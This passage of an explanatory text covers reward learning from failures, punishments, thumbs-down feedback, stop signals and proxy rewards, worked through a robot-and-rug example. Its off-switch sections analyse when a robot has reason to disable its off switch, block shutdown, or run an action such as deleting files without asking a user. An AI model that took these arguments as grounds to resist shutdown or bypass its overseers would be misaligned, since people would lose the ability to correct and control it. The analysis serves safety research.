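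Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, showed how to use failed runs in inverse reinforcement learning. Their method needs recordings of both successes and failures, which a person must sort into two sets.

### Moving away from failed runs

The method starts from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with the successful runs in the role of the expert. Many policies can match those runs on average, so the robot takes the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the one whose actions are as random as the condition allows. It guesses the weights, works out the policy they imply, counts that policy's features and adjusts:

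w_D ← w_D − α (μ_π − μ_D)

Here μ_π is the average feature count of the robot's policy, μ_D is that of the successful runs, and α is the step size. If the robot crosses more rug cells than the successful runs did, the weight on rug cells falls.

The failed runs have their own average, μ_F. Shiarlis and colleagues first considered requiring the policy to keep a minimum distance from μ_F, but this made the optimisation too difficult. They added a bonus for distance instead, so that the robot in effect maximises

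causal entropy + ‖μ_π − μ_F‖² / 2λ

while still matching the successes. The larger the constant λ, the less the failures count. Solving this problem gives a second set of weights:

w_F = (μ_π − μ_F) / λ

The learned reward function adds the two sets of weights together.

Suppose the robot in the rug room currently takes the direct path one time in four and the 6-step detour otherwise, so it averages 0.5 rug cells and 5.5 steps. The failed runs all took the direct path, with 2 rug cells and 4 steps. At λ = 1, the failure weights are −1.5 for each rug cell and +1.5 for each step. The first weight correctly penalizes crossing the rug, but the second rewards extra steps, because the failed runs happened to be short. The successful runs limit this problem because they took 6 steps, so if the robot starts using the 8-step detour, the matching rule lowers the weight on steps again. Reaching the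 goal gets no failure weight, since the robot and the failed runs all reached it.

The robot adjusts the success weights in small steps but recalculates the failure weights from scratch in every round. The further it gets from the failures, the more strongly these weights push it away, so its behaviour can swing back and forth. Shiarlis and colleagues steadied it by annealing λ, or gradually reducing it, during training. They start with a λ so large that the failures hardly count, then multiply it by a factor below 1 in each round until it reaches a set minimum. The robot therefore learns mainly from the successes at first and takes more account of the failures later.

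They tested the method in a simulated room where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. With successes and failures from five starting positions each, it earned more true reward in new situations than the standard method, averaged over 20 runs. It still did better when the successes covered 2,000 starting positions and the failures only five. The failures also helped when they resembled the successes, with the robot reaching the target but hitting the obstacle. The standard method had learned a reward function that was flat around the obstacle, and the failures added a dip there. A simulated factory with 512 states gave similar results.

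The last experiment used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot around people, and 59 failures that the researchers staged in a simulator by running into people or following them. Because the true reward was unknown, the researchers ran the standard method on each set and treated the two resulting reward functions as the truth. The new method again did better. But these reward functions were linear in the same features that the new method used, so the test could not reveal whether a feature was missing. Also, none of the failures in these experiments came from someone trying to do the task and failing. In the earlier simulations, they came from an agent with a different reward function, such as one that favoured collisions.

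### Which feature was at fault

Failures from sincere attempts are harder to interpret. A successful run is worth imitating as a whole, but a failed one may have been wrong throughout or right in all but one detail. A demonstration implies that the chosen behavior earns at least as much reward as every alternative, while a failure implies only that at least one alternative would have earned more.

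How much this matters depends on what else the robot is unsure about. Suppose it takes a failure of the direct path to mean that the owner would have picked one of the other two options, with β = 1. If it knows the value of the goal, the failure raises the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.881, the same as a demonstration of the detour does. Now suppose the goal is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3. The demonstration still raises the probability to 0.857, but the failure raises it only to 0.694, because the owner may have objected to the rug or may have thought the goal wasn't worth the walk.

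A more detailed label can narrow down what went wrong in a failed attempt. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), a method from 2011 had people sort failed attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. People can also make the mistake clear by failing on purpose. In the rug room, the owner could steer the robot back and forth across the rug without going near the goal, which would leave little doubt about what was wrong.

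*Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) describes a task by how the robot should distribute its time across regions. Positive demonstrations add to this distribution and negative ones subtract from it, and a controller then moves the robot to match the result. In a simulated cleaning task, a robot arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it. With five positive demonstrations, the robot sometimes hit the object. With two negative ones, it rarely hit the object but left much of the table dirty. With three positive and two negative ones, it had no collisions in ten trials and a median success rate of 100%. This mixed set also contained five demonstrations, so its advantage over the purely positive set did not come from having more of them.

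Their evidence from ordinary people is less direct. The negative examples were early failed attempts by 24 novices who had tried to balance a simulated pole on a cart in an earlier study. Adding these kept the pole upright for longer than positive examples alone (p < 0.001), but the novices had been trying to succeed, so it remains to be shown how well novices demonstrate mistakes on purpose. The method also learns where to spend time rather than a reward function, so it has no weights that specify how many extra steps the rug is worth.

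### Blaming the last state

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, settle the question of blame by assumption. They define a trap as a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, such as one where it has knocked the object it was pushing off the table. They then assume that every failed run ends in a trap. Since later states are more likely to be traps, the weight of a state grows with its time step t in a run of T steps:

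w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1))^t

The constant α sets how strongly the weight concentrates at the end. Each state gets the label +w(t) if its run succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, and a neural network learns to predict these labels. People supply only the initial successes. The robot then trains on the predicted rewards, produces new successes and failures, and repeats the process.

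In a simulated maze with hidden traps, this method reached an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the best competitor, which also learned from failures. In a harder maze, it reached 201 against 114. Replacing the time weights with constant weights of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return. These mazes suit the assumption that the end of the run is to blame, because they contain real traps. But the method also did best on Ant, where a simulated four-legged body has to run with no goal to reach, scoring 2,426 against 1,872. The assumption can therefore be a useful rule of thumb even where it is not true.

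The rug room shows how this labeling can go wrong. In the basic version, any run that reaches the goal is a success, so the rug cells on the direct path would get positive labels. For tasks without a clear success, Li and colleagues sort runs by whether their total reward passes a threshold. With w = 3 and a threshold of 0, the direct path (−2) counts as a failure and the detour (2) as a success. If the rug covers the second and third cells of the direct path and α = 1, the labels along it are −0.03, −0.22, −0.73 and −1, so the goal gets the most negative label even though reaching it was the only good part of the run.

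The detour labels the same goal +1. With one run of each kind, the network's best prediction for the goal is 0, while the last cell before it on the detour gets 0.90. A robot maximising this reward would wait beside the goal instead of entering it. Later rounds might correct the error, since waiting would count as a failure. But sorting runs this way requires knowing their true total reward, which a system learning from people doesn't have. The assumption behind the labels resembles Wang and Fitzgerald's idea that a situation gets steadily worse until someone intervenes, and it has the same weakness when the mistake came early or in the middle.

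Another approach avoids assigning blame by using only how bad each run was. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an upper bound is given on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each bound is an inequality that can narrow the set of feasible reward functions.

Suppose one demonstrator takes the direct path and falls at most 4 short of the best reward, while another takes the 8-step detour and falls at most 2 short. The first bound implies w ≤ 3, and the second implies w ≥ 1. For every w between these limits, the 6-step detour is best or tied for best, although nobody demonstrated it. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of reward functions consistent with the bounds. They also prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the reward functions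 that favour the best behaviour, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

One test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. Under the learned reward, the truly best behaviour scored 0.389 below the top-scoring behaviour with one demonstrator and 0.043 below it with 20. With a standard maximum-entropy method, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method rewarded whatever the demonstrators did most. In another test, with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and made faulty calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the correct answer received a higher learned score than a nearly correct one 75% of the time.

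The drawback is that somebody has to supply the bounds. If the bound on the direct path were 1 instead of 4, it would imply w ≤ 1.5, which rules out the true value. If the bound on the long detour were 4 instead of 2, it would rule out nothing. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error. Their bounds also only limit how bad a run was, so the method treats poor runs as weak positive evidence and does not use the fact that someone disliked them.

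### Punishment relative to expectation

People also give negative feedback while the system is acting, by scolding it or pressing a button. Treating praise and punishment as a reward for the system to maximise often fails. For example, a robot that earns praise for getting back on the path can step off again to earn more. In two experiments with virtual animals, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* found that people's feedback was closer to a comment on the action, such as "that was good", than to a reward to maximise.

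People who comment on behaviour judge it against some standard, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this standard depends on the learner. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, each dog either walked straight through the green cells, took a needlessly long way round, or took the best path. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The table gives the average feedback for the dog's first step in that round.

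| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Through the green cells | +9.8 |
| Long way round | −18.3 |
| Best path | −10.8 |

People were more likely to reward the same step in a dog that had been doing worse. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, which is the expected total reward after an action minus that of the learner's usual behaviour. This explains why trainers stop praising a learner that has mastered a task. A system that assumes feedback does not depend on its usual behaviour can treat the lack of praise as disapproval and unlearn what it was taught.

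The experiment doesn't fit the advantage function perfectly. A dog that does exactly what it usually does has an advantage of zero, yet the workers gave those dogs −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog's behavior partly with what it had done before and partly with what they wanted it to do. The workers also knew in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so some of their expectations came from the instructions.

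For reward learning, the model of the person therefore needs to include what they expected. One way to do this is to treat a punishment as a Boltzmann-rational choice of the expected behaviour over what the robot did. Suppose the owner punishes the robot for taking the direct path, with β = 1. If they expected the detour, the probability of w = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.892, the same as when they picked the detour in a comparison. If they expected the robot to stand still, it rises to 0.980. This punishment is much stronger evidence that the owner minds the robot crossing the rug, because an owner who didn't mind would be unlikely to prefer a robot that does nothing to one that reaches the goal.

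If the robot guesses wrong about what the owner expected, it can misjudge the strength of the evidence or even draw a false conclusion. Suppose the owner punishes the 8-step detour because they expected the 6-step one. Neither path touches the rug, so the probability of w = 3 should stay at 0.5. But a robot that assumes the owner expected the direct path will lower it to 0.108 and start walking over the rug.

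### Bad answers without a better partner

Chatbot users face a similar choice when they press thumbs-down. Standard methods for training on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), need a better answer to the same question, and a thumbs-down comes without one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, solved this by replacing the missing partner with an average. For a bad answer, their method maximises

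σ(b (z₀ − r))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. The reference point z₀ estimates the average r over the model's own answers, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the bad answer less likely relative to the model's answers in general. For a good answer, the sign inside the brackets flips. The effect fades when r is far from z₀ in either direction, so the method largely ignores answers for which r strongly conflicts with the label. This reduces the harm from wrong labels, but it also limits what the model learns from difficult answers that are labelled correctly.

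When they discarded 90% of the good answers in their experiments and gave the rest more weight, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained with DPO. To rule out hidden pairs, they also trained on a single answer per question. GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, although the margins of error overlap. The reference point z₀ resembles the expectation in the dog experiment, but it depends on the model's probabilities rather than on what users have come to expect. If users judge chatbots as people judged the dogs, they could give a thumbs-down today to an answer that pleased them last year.

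Later work extended this approach. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a 2025 method that trains the model as a classifier to tell thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones. Its loss is provably an upper bound on the DPO loss. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word. A language model acting as judge chose the trained model's output over the original's in 65.9% of cases on one data set and 62.3% on another.

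A model can even improve without any good examples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using only the models' own wrong answers, only their right answers, or both. The table shows the percentage of problems on a standard test that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

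| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 76.6 | 96.3 |

When the model answers incorrectly, the update lowers the score of each token in its answer and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.5 and the alternatives had 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the four scores change in proportion to −0.25, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so most of the increase goes to the most likely alternative. Training on correct answers instead lowers the scores of all alternatives, including other correct ones, which explains the drop at 256 attempts.

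This works only if the second choice is usually better, and Zhu and colleagues used models that already knew a lot of mathematics. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that once enough prohibitions have narrowed the options, a pretrained language model is competent enough to supply acceptable answers. It also argues that negative feedback inherently carries more information than positive feedback. In the rug example, however, a failure was only as informative as a demonstration when the rug alone was in doubt, and less informative when the goal was in doubt too. A strong pretrained model is closer to the first case, because it has few plausible alternatives left. Zhu and colleagues also had a program that checked each answer, whereas a thumbs-down may reflect tone, length or the user's mood.

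The choice of wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A near miss shares most of its features with a correct answer, so fewer features could explain why it is wrong. The paper trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

The training objective has to penalize negative examples, because a written warning in the training text is not enough. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code surrounded by warnings not to use it. These models produced insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without the warnings.

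Language models can also receive negative feedback while they work, without any training. *Seq@K* (October 2026) compares telling a model only that its last attempt failed with having it try again from scratch. On two programming tests, the feedback raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 percentage points after five attempts, because the model could infer why its code had failed. Two other models gained at most 3.3 points. On tasks graded against a list of criteria, the average gain across six models was about 1 point, and critiques helped much more when the critic had seen the list.

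## Stop signals and what switching a robot off reveals

Someone who sees a robot heading for a vase will probably reach for the off button first. Pressing it ends the run without showing the robot a better one. The button works only if the robot hasn't disabled it, and a robot that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to disable it, because it can't collect more reward once it is off. A robot that is unsure of its reward function may have a reason to keep the button working.

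### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it but aims to do what is best for the human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

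Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0, so the robot would rather act than switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it defers to a rational human, the human allows the action when U is +4 and stops it when U is −6, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

The same argument works for any distribution. A rational human always picks the better of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, its average can't be below what the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. In the example, deferring gains 1.8, because three times in ten the human prevents a loss of 6.

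The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning disabled the robot one time in ten regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, less than the 1.0 from acting at once.

The robot also has to be unsure to gain from deferring. If other feedback raised the probability of +4 from 0.7 to 0.95, the gain from deferring to a rational human would shrink from 1.8 to 0.3. Successful reward learning therefore weakens the robot's reason to keep its off switch. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more readily but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also pointed out that the game is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the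 robot had another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### People who stop the wrong things

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 2.8(1 − p) − 1.8p = 2.8 − 4.6p, which falls to 1.0, the value of acting at once, when p is about 0.39. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, deferring stops being better once p reaches just 0.07. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might get this decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

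Deferring and acting lead to different results only when the human stops the robot, so deferring is better exactly when the action's expected value, given a stop, is negative. The threshold is p = 0.39, where a stop raises the probability that the action is bad from 0.3 to 0.4 and the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. At p = 0.45, a stop still raises that probability to 0.34, but the expected value is positive. The robot would learn something from the stop without having a reason to allow it.

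Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error only when the robot's belief about U is normally distributed and errors become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the human chooses correctly in each case.

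A robot that would otherwise act can have a reason to resist a human who stops good actions, but it loses nothing by deferring to one who only fails to stop bad ones. In the example, deferring to a human who never stops anything is worth 1.0, the same as acting. Deferring is worse than acting if the human stops every bad action but also more than 64% of the good ones.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this analysis treats a person who errs as trying to minimise their own utility, and that the robot never learns what the person wants. In their version, the person first sends the robot some comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates the person's utility from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

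They proved that a robot with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to a fallible human. If communication itself reduces utility, such a robot doesn't gain by deferring even to a rational human. In their 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred, unlike robots that kept a probability distribution. Many practical reward-learning methods keep only a best estimate, including Bajcsy and colleagues' method for learning from pushes. In the model behind these results, a robot using that method would have no reason to wait for a fallible person's approval.

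A later paper in the same framework, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), includes the shutdown command with the comparisons in the human's message. The robot then receives the command as one piece of evidence among several before choosing whether to block the shutdown.

### People who know less than the machine

A rational person can also stop a good action because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

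| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and stops it, while a user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and lets it run. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant therefore has a reason to run some code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

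The example also shows that a system should treat a stop as evidence of what the user expected, given what they knew. When the assistant always asks, half of all stops block code that would have been worth +3. An assistant that treated each stop as evidence of the actual outcome would wrongly learn that running legacy code on version 1.0 is bad. When the assistant asks only about modern code, the user can infer the code type from being asked, and every stop is correct.

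Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to one who knows nothing beyond that. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking. The user's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user gets to stop fewer actions. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff may leave out part of what people want, in which case a higher payoff doesn't fully justify bypassing them.

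### What a stop reveals about the reward

In the off-switch game, the robot uses a stop signal only to make the current decision. To learn a reward function from the signal, the robot can use the grounding by Jeon and colleagues, which compares stopping in place with continuing along the planned path.

Suppose the rug's owner stops the robot one step along the direct path, before it reaches the rug. Halting gives a total reward of −1, for the step already taken, while continuing gives 4 if w = 0 and −2 if w = 3. With β = 1, the probability of a stop is 0.007 if w = 0 and 0.731 if w = 3, so the stop raises the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.991. A comparison between the direct path and the detour raised it only to 0.892. The stop is stronger evidence because the owner gave up the goal to keep the robot off the rug. In the limit of large β, the stop implies w ≥ 2.5, whereas the comparison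 implied only w ≥ 1.

However, the stop does not show what the robot should do instead, because the detour is in neither option. The robot can infer that the detour is best only because it already knows the value of the goal and the penalty for each step. If, before the stop, the goal is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, the stop raises the probability of w = 3 only to 0.773. It also raises the probability that the goal is worth 3 to 0.670, since the owner may have thought the trip pointless. Partly for this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues recommend stops only as a supplement to another type of feedback, and Larian and colleagues found that stops leave more reward functions possible than the other types they studied.

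The robot can learn more if it considers what else the owner could have done. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the owner's choice to switch a robot off rather than correct it as evidence. Suppose the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the detour with no effort. Switching it off instead suggests that the detour was no good either, and the probability that the goal is worth only 3 rises to 0.962. But this inference depends on the assumption that the push takes no effort. If the button is within reach and the robot is across the room, the owner's choice is much weaker evidence.

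A stop also reveals little about how bad the outcome would have been. In this model, an owner with w = 3 would stop the robot 73% of the time, and an owner with w = 30 would stop it practically every time. One stop therefore multiplies the odds of w = 30 over w = 3 by only 1.37. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that human interference is a credible signal that carrying on could be catastrophic, and a stronger one if people can also express how worried they are. The rug calculation supports the second claim, because a plain off button gives the same signal for a scuffed rug as for a ruined one.

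This grounding also assumes that the person knows what the robot was going to do. Suppose the robot had planned to turn onto the detour after its first step, and the owner stopped it only because it seemed to be heading for the rug. The robot would compare halting with its real plan. Neither touches the rug, so the probability of w = 3 would stay at 0.5. If the robot was unsure how much the goal was worth, it would wrongly lower its estimate. As with punishment, the robot needs a model of what the person expected.

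### Late stops and runs that nobody stops

A stop can also come too late for the robot to learn anything about w from it. Suppose the rug covers the second and third cells of the direct path, and the owner stops the robot only after it has crossed both. The damage is the same whether the robot halts or carries on, so the rug cancels out of the comparison.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a different choice set. It assumes the person sees the whole planned path and picks the best moment to end it. The table compares the two models in the rug room, with β = 1.

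| Owner stops the robot after | Probability of w = 3, halting against carrying on | Probability of w = 3, choosing the best moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, before the rug | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| 2 steps, on the rug | 0.950 | 0.649 |
| 3 steps, across the rug | 0.500 | 0.084 |

In the second model, the owner has seen the robot's plan, so a late stop is evidence that they do not mind the robot being on the rug. If they minded, they would have stopped it sooner. This makes sense for someone reviewing a plan on a screen, but it poorly describes someone who looks up from a book, sees the robot on the rug and shouts.

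Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model a supervisor who reacts to what has already gone wrong. They use a hazard model, a tool from statistics that gives the probability of an event at each moment, provided it hasn't happened yet. The probability of a stop at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ(Δ_τ + ρΔ_{τ−1} + ρ²Δ_{τ−2} + …))

Here Δ_t is the suboptimality of the action at step t, the value lost by taking that action instead of the best one available. The constant λ measures how easily the supervisor loses patience. The constant ρ, which is at most 1, sets how long earlier mistakes count. The probability that the first stop comes at step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

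In the rug room, suppose the detour leaves the direct path after the first cell and runs alongside the rug. If w = 3, the first step loses nothing. Stepping onto the rug loses 3, continuing to the second rug cell instead of stepping off loses another 1, and the last step to the goal loses nothing. With λ = 1/3 and ρ = 0.1, the probabilities of a stop at the four steps are 0, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.04. If w = 0, the direct path contains no mistakes, so all four probabilities are 0.

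A stop on or just after the rug therefore makes the robot certain that w = 3, even for the late stop that the other two models get wrong. This certainty is excessive because the formula doesn't allow for accidental stops. The formula also gives a stop after the first step zero probability for any w, since nothing has gone wrong yet. The model therefore can't account for an owner who stops the robot then because they can see where it is going.

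The model also learns from runs that nobody stops. Statisticians call such a run right-censored, meaning that no stop had happened when observation ended, though one might have happened later. The probability of an unstopped run is the product of 1 − h(τ) over all its steps. If the robot crosses the whole rug room without a stop, that product is 0.228 for w = 3 and 1 for w = 0, so the probability of w = 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.186. If the owner never forgets a mistake (ρ = 1), that probability falls to 0.025. If the recording ends after the first step, it stays at 0.5, because even an owner who minds the rug had no reason to intervene yet. An unstopped run is evidence only if the owner was watching, not if they were in another room.

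*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots with human help, uses a simpler rule than the hazard model. When a person intervenes, the rule subtracts a penalty, smaller for earlier steps, from the reward of each of the last few steps. It does this without identifying which step was a mistake. If the owner stops the robot just before the rug, the rule penalises the bare floor the robot has just crossed. A run without interventions gets no penalty. The rule is meant to supplement a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't have to identify the whole reward function. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) goes further and assumes that the reward is already known. It uses stops only to keep the robot from wasting time in unpromising states, which speeds up training, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but makes the robot's behaviour slightly worse.

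Baur and colleagues tested how much a system can learn from stops alone in three small grid worlds. They trained a policy on each learned reward function and scored it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With 256 watched runs, the scores were 84.1 in a world with a cliff, 90.0 in one with a single distant goal and 46.1 in one with traps. With 64 runs, they fell to 16.9, 15.0 and 41.7 respectively. The learned reward functions marked the bad regions clearly but contained little information about where to go.

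These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers simulated the supervisor with the same formula that the system used to interpret the stops. When they made the simulated supervisor 20 times less sensitive to mistakes than the system assumed, the score fell to 29.0 in the cliff world and 20.0 in the world with the distant goal. One reason is that the system treats the absence of a stop as stronger evidence than it is. In the rug room, this less sensitive owner with w = 3 would let the robot cross 93% of the time, so an unstopped run should lower the probability of w = 3 only to 0.482. A robot that assumed the original λ would lower it to 0.186.

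The same problem affects models based on β. If the owner's true β is 0.1, a stop after the first step should raise the probability of w = 3 to only 0.582, but a robot that assumes β = 1 will raise it to 0.991. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They estimate β beforehand by giving people a known reward function and observing when those people stop the robot. If that isn't possible, they recommend guessing low.

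## Proxy rewards as evidence about what the designer wanted

People give pushes, punishments and stop signals in response to one run of behaviour. A reward function scores every possible run, including runs in situations its designer never thought about, as with the robot tested only in bare rooms. To avoid the errors this can cause, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written reward function, or proxy reward, as an observation about the true reward, in the same way as a push or a demonstration.

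### How the inference works

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the setting they had in mind and tested in. The choice set contains every proxy the designer might have written, and the grounding maps each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. The probability of a proxy is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

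Here w̃ is the proxy's weights and w* is the true weights. φ̃ is the average feature count of the robot's behaviour when it pursues w̃ in the training environment, so w* · φ̃ is the true reward that this behaviour earns there. β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies.

The proxy's weights affect this probability only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training are equally likely, whatever the true reward. In the bare room, every value of w produces the same path, so a designer with w = 3 is as likely to write w = 0 as one who doesn't mind the rug. The probability of w = 3 therefore stays at 0.5. In the room with the rug, a robot that takes the proxy literally values the direct path at 4 and the detour at 2, so it crosses the rug. A robot that treats the proxy as evidence values the direct path at 1 on average and the detour at 2, so it takes the detour.

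The same proxy is strong evidence if the designer tested it in the room with the rug. Suppose they could write either w = 0 or w = 3, with β = 1. They write w = 0, watch the robot cross the rug and leave the proxy unchanged. The probability of w = 3 then falls to 0.020, the same as if they had picked the direct path in a comparison. The robot therefore needs to know both the proxy and where the designer tested it.

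### The normalising constant

To turn the formula into a probability, the robot divides by a normalising constant, Z(w), which is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. It can't skip this step, because Z depends on the true reward. Suppose the designer tests in the room with the rug and writes w = 3, which produces the detour. The detour is worth 2 whether or not the designer minds the rug, so the exponential is 7.39 in both cases and can't distinguish them. But Z is 7.52 if the true w is 3 and 61.99 if it is 0, because a designer who didn't mind the rug could have got more reward with the other proxy. Dividing by Z gives the same probabilities as when the owner picked the detour in a comparison, so the probability of w = 3 again rises to 0.892.

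The sum over proxies is quick to compute when there are only two, but with infinitely many the robot would have to solve a new planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up only those terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. This is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning from β imaginary demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour in training. In the rug room with β = 1, it gives w = 3 a probability of 0.881, the same as one real demonstration of the detour would.

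### Planning for the worst case

After the inference, the robot has a probability for each possible reward function and must still decide what to do. Maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores uncertainty about them. In the rug example, this leads to the detour only because the odds started out even. If the robot had initially given w = 3 a probability of 0.2, the test in the bare room would not have changed that probability. The direct path would then be worth 2.8 on average, and the robot would cross the rug.

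Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. Their robot samples possible weights and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case score across the sample. The direct path's worst score is −2 and the detour's is 2, so the robot takes the detour as long as the sample includes w = 3.

This kind of planning depends on where the zero point lies, which doesn't affect expected reward. Rewards are relative, so the robot has to measure each path against some reference. The table shows how the choice of reference affects the robot's decision when its beliefs stay the same.

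| Reference | Direct path at worst | Detour at worst | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct path | 0 | −2 | Direct path |
| The detour | −4 | 0 | Detour |
| The run in the bare training room | −6 | −2 | Detour |

If the reference is a particular path, the robot leaves that path only for an alternative that is better under every set of weights in the sample. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from training as the reference. They think this worked because their test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best reference to vary from case to case. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. When the worst case is taken at each step, the sample needs at least one set of weights that penalises any given dangerous terrain, and different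 sets can cover different terrains. When it is taken over the whole trajectory, a single set has to penalise all of them.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

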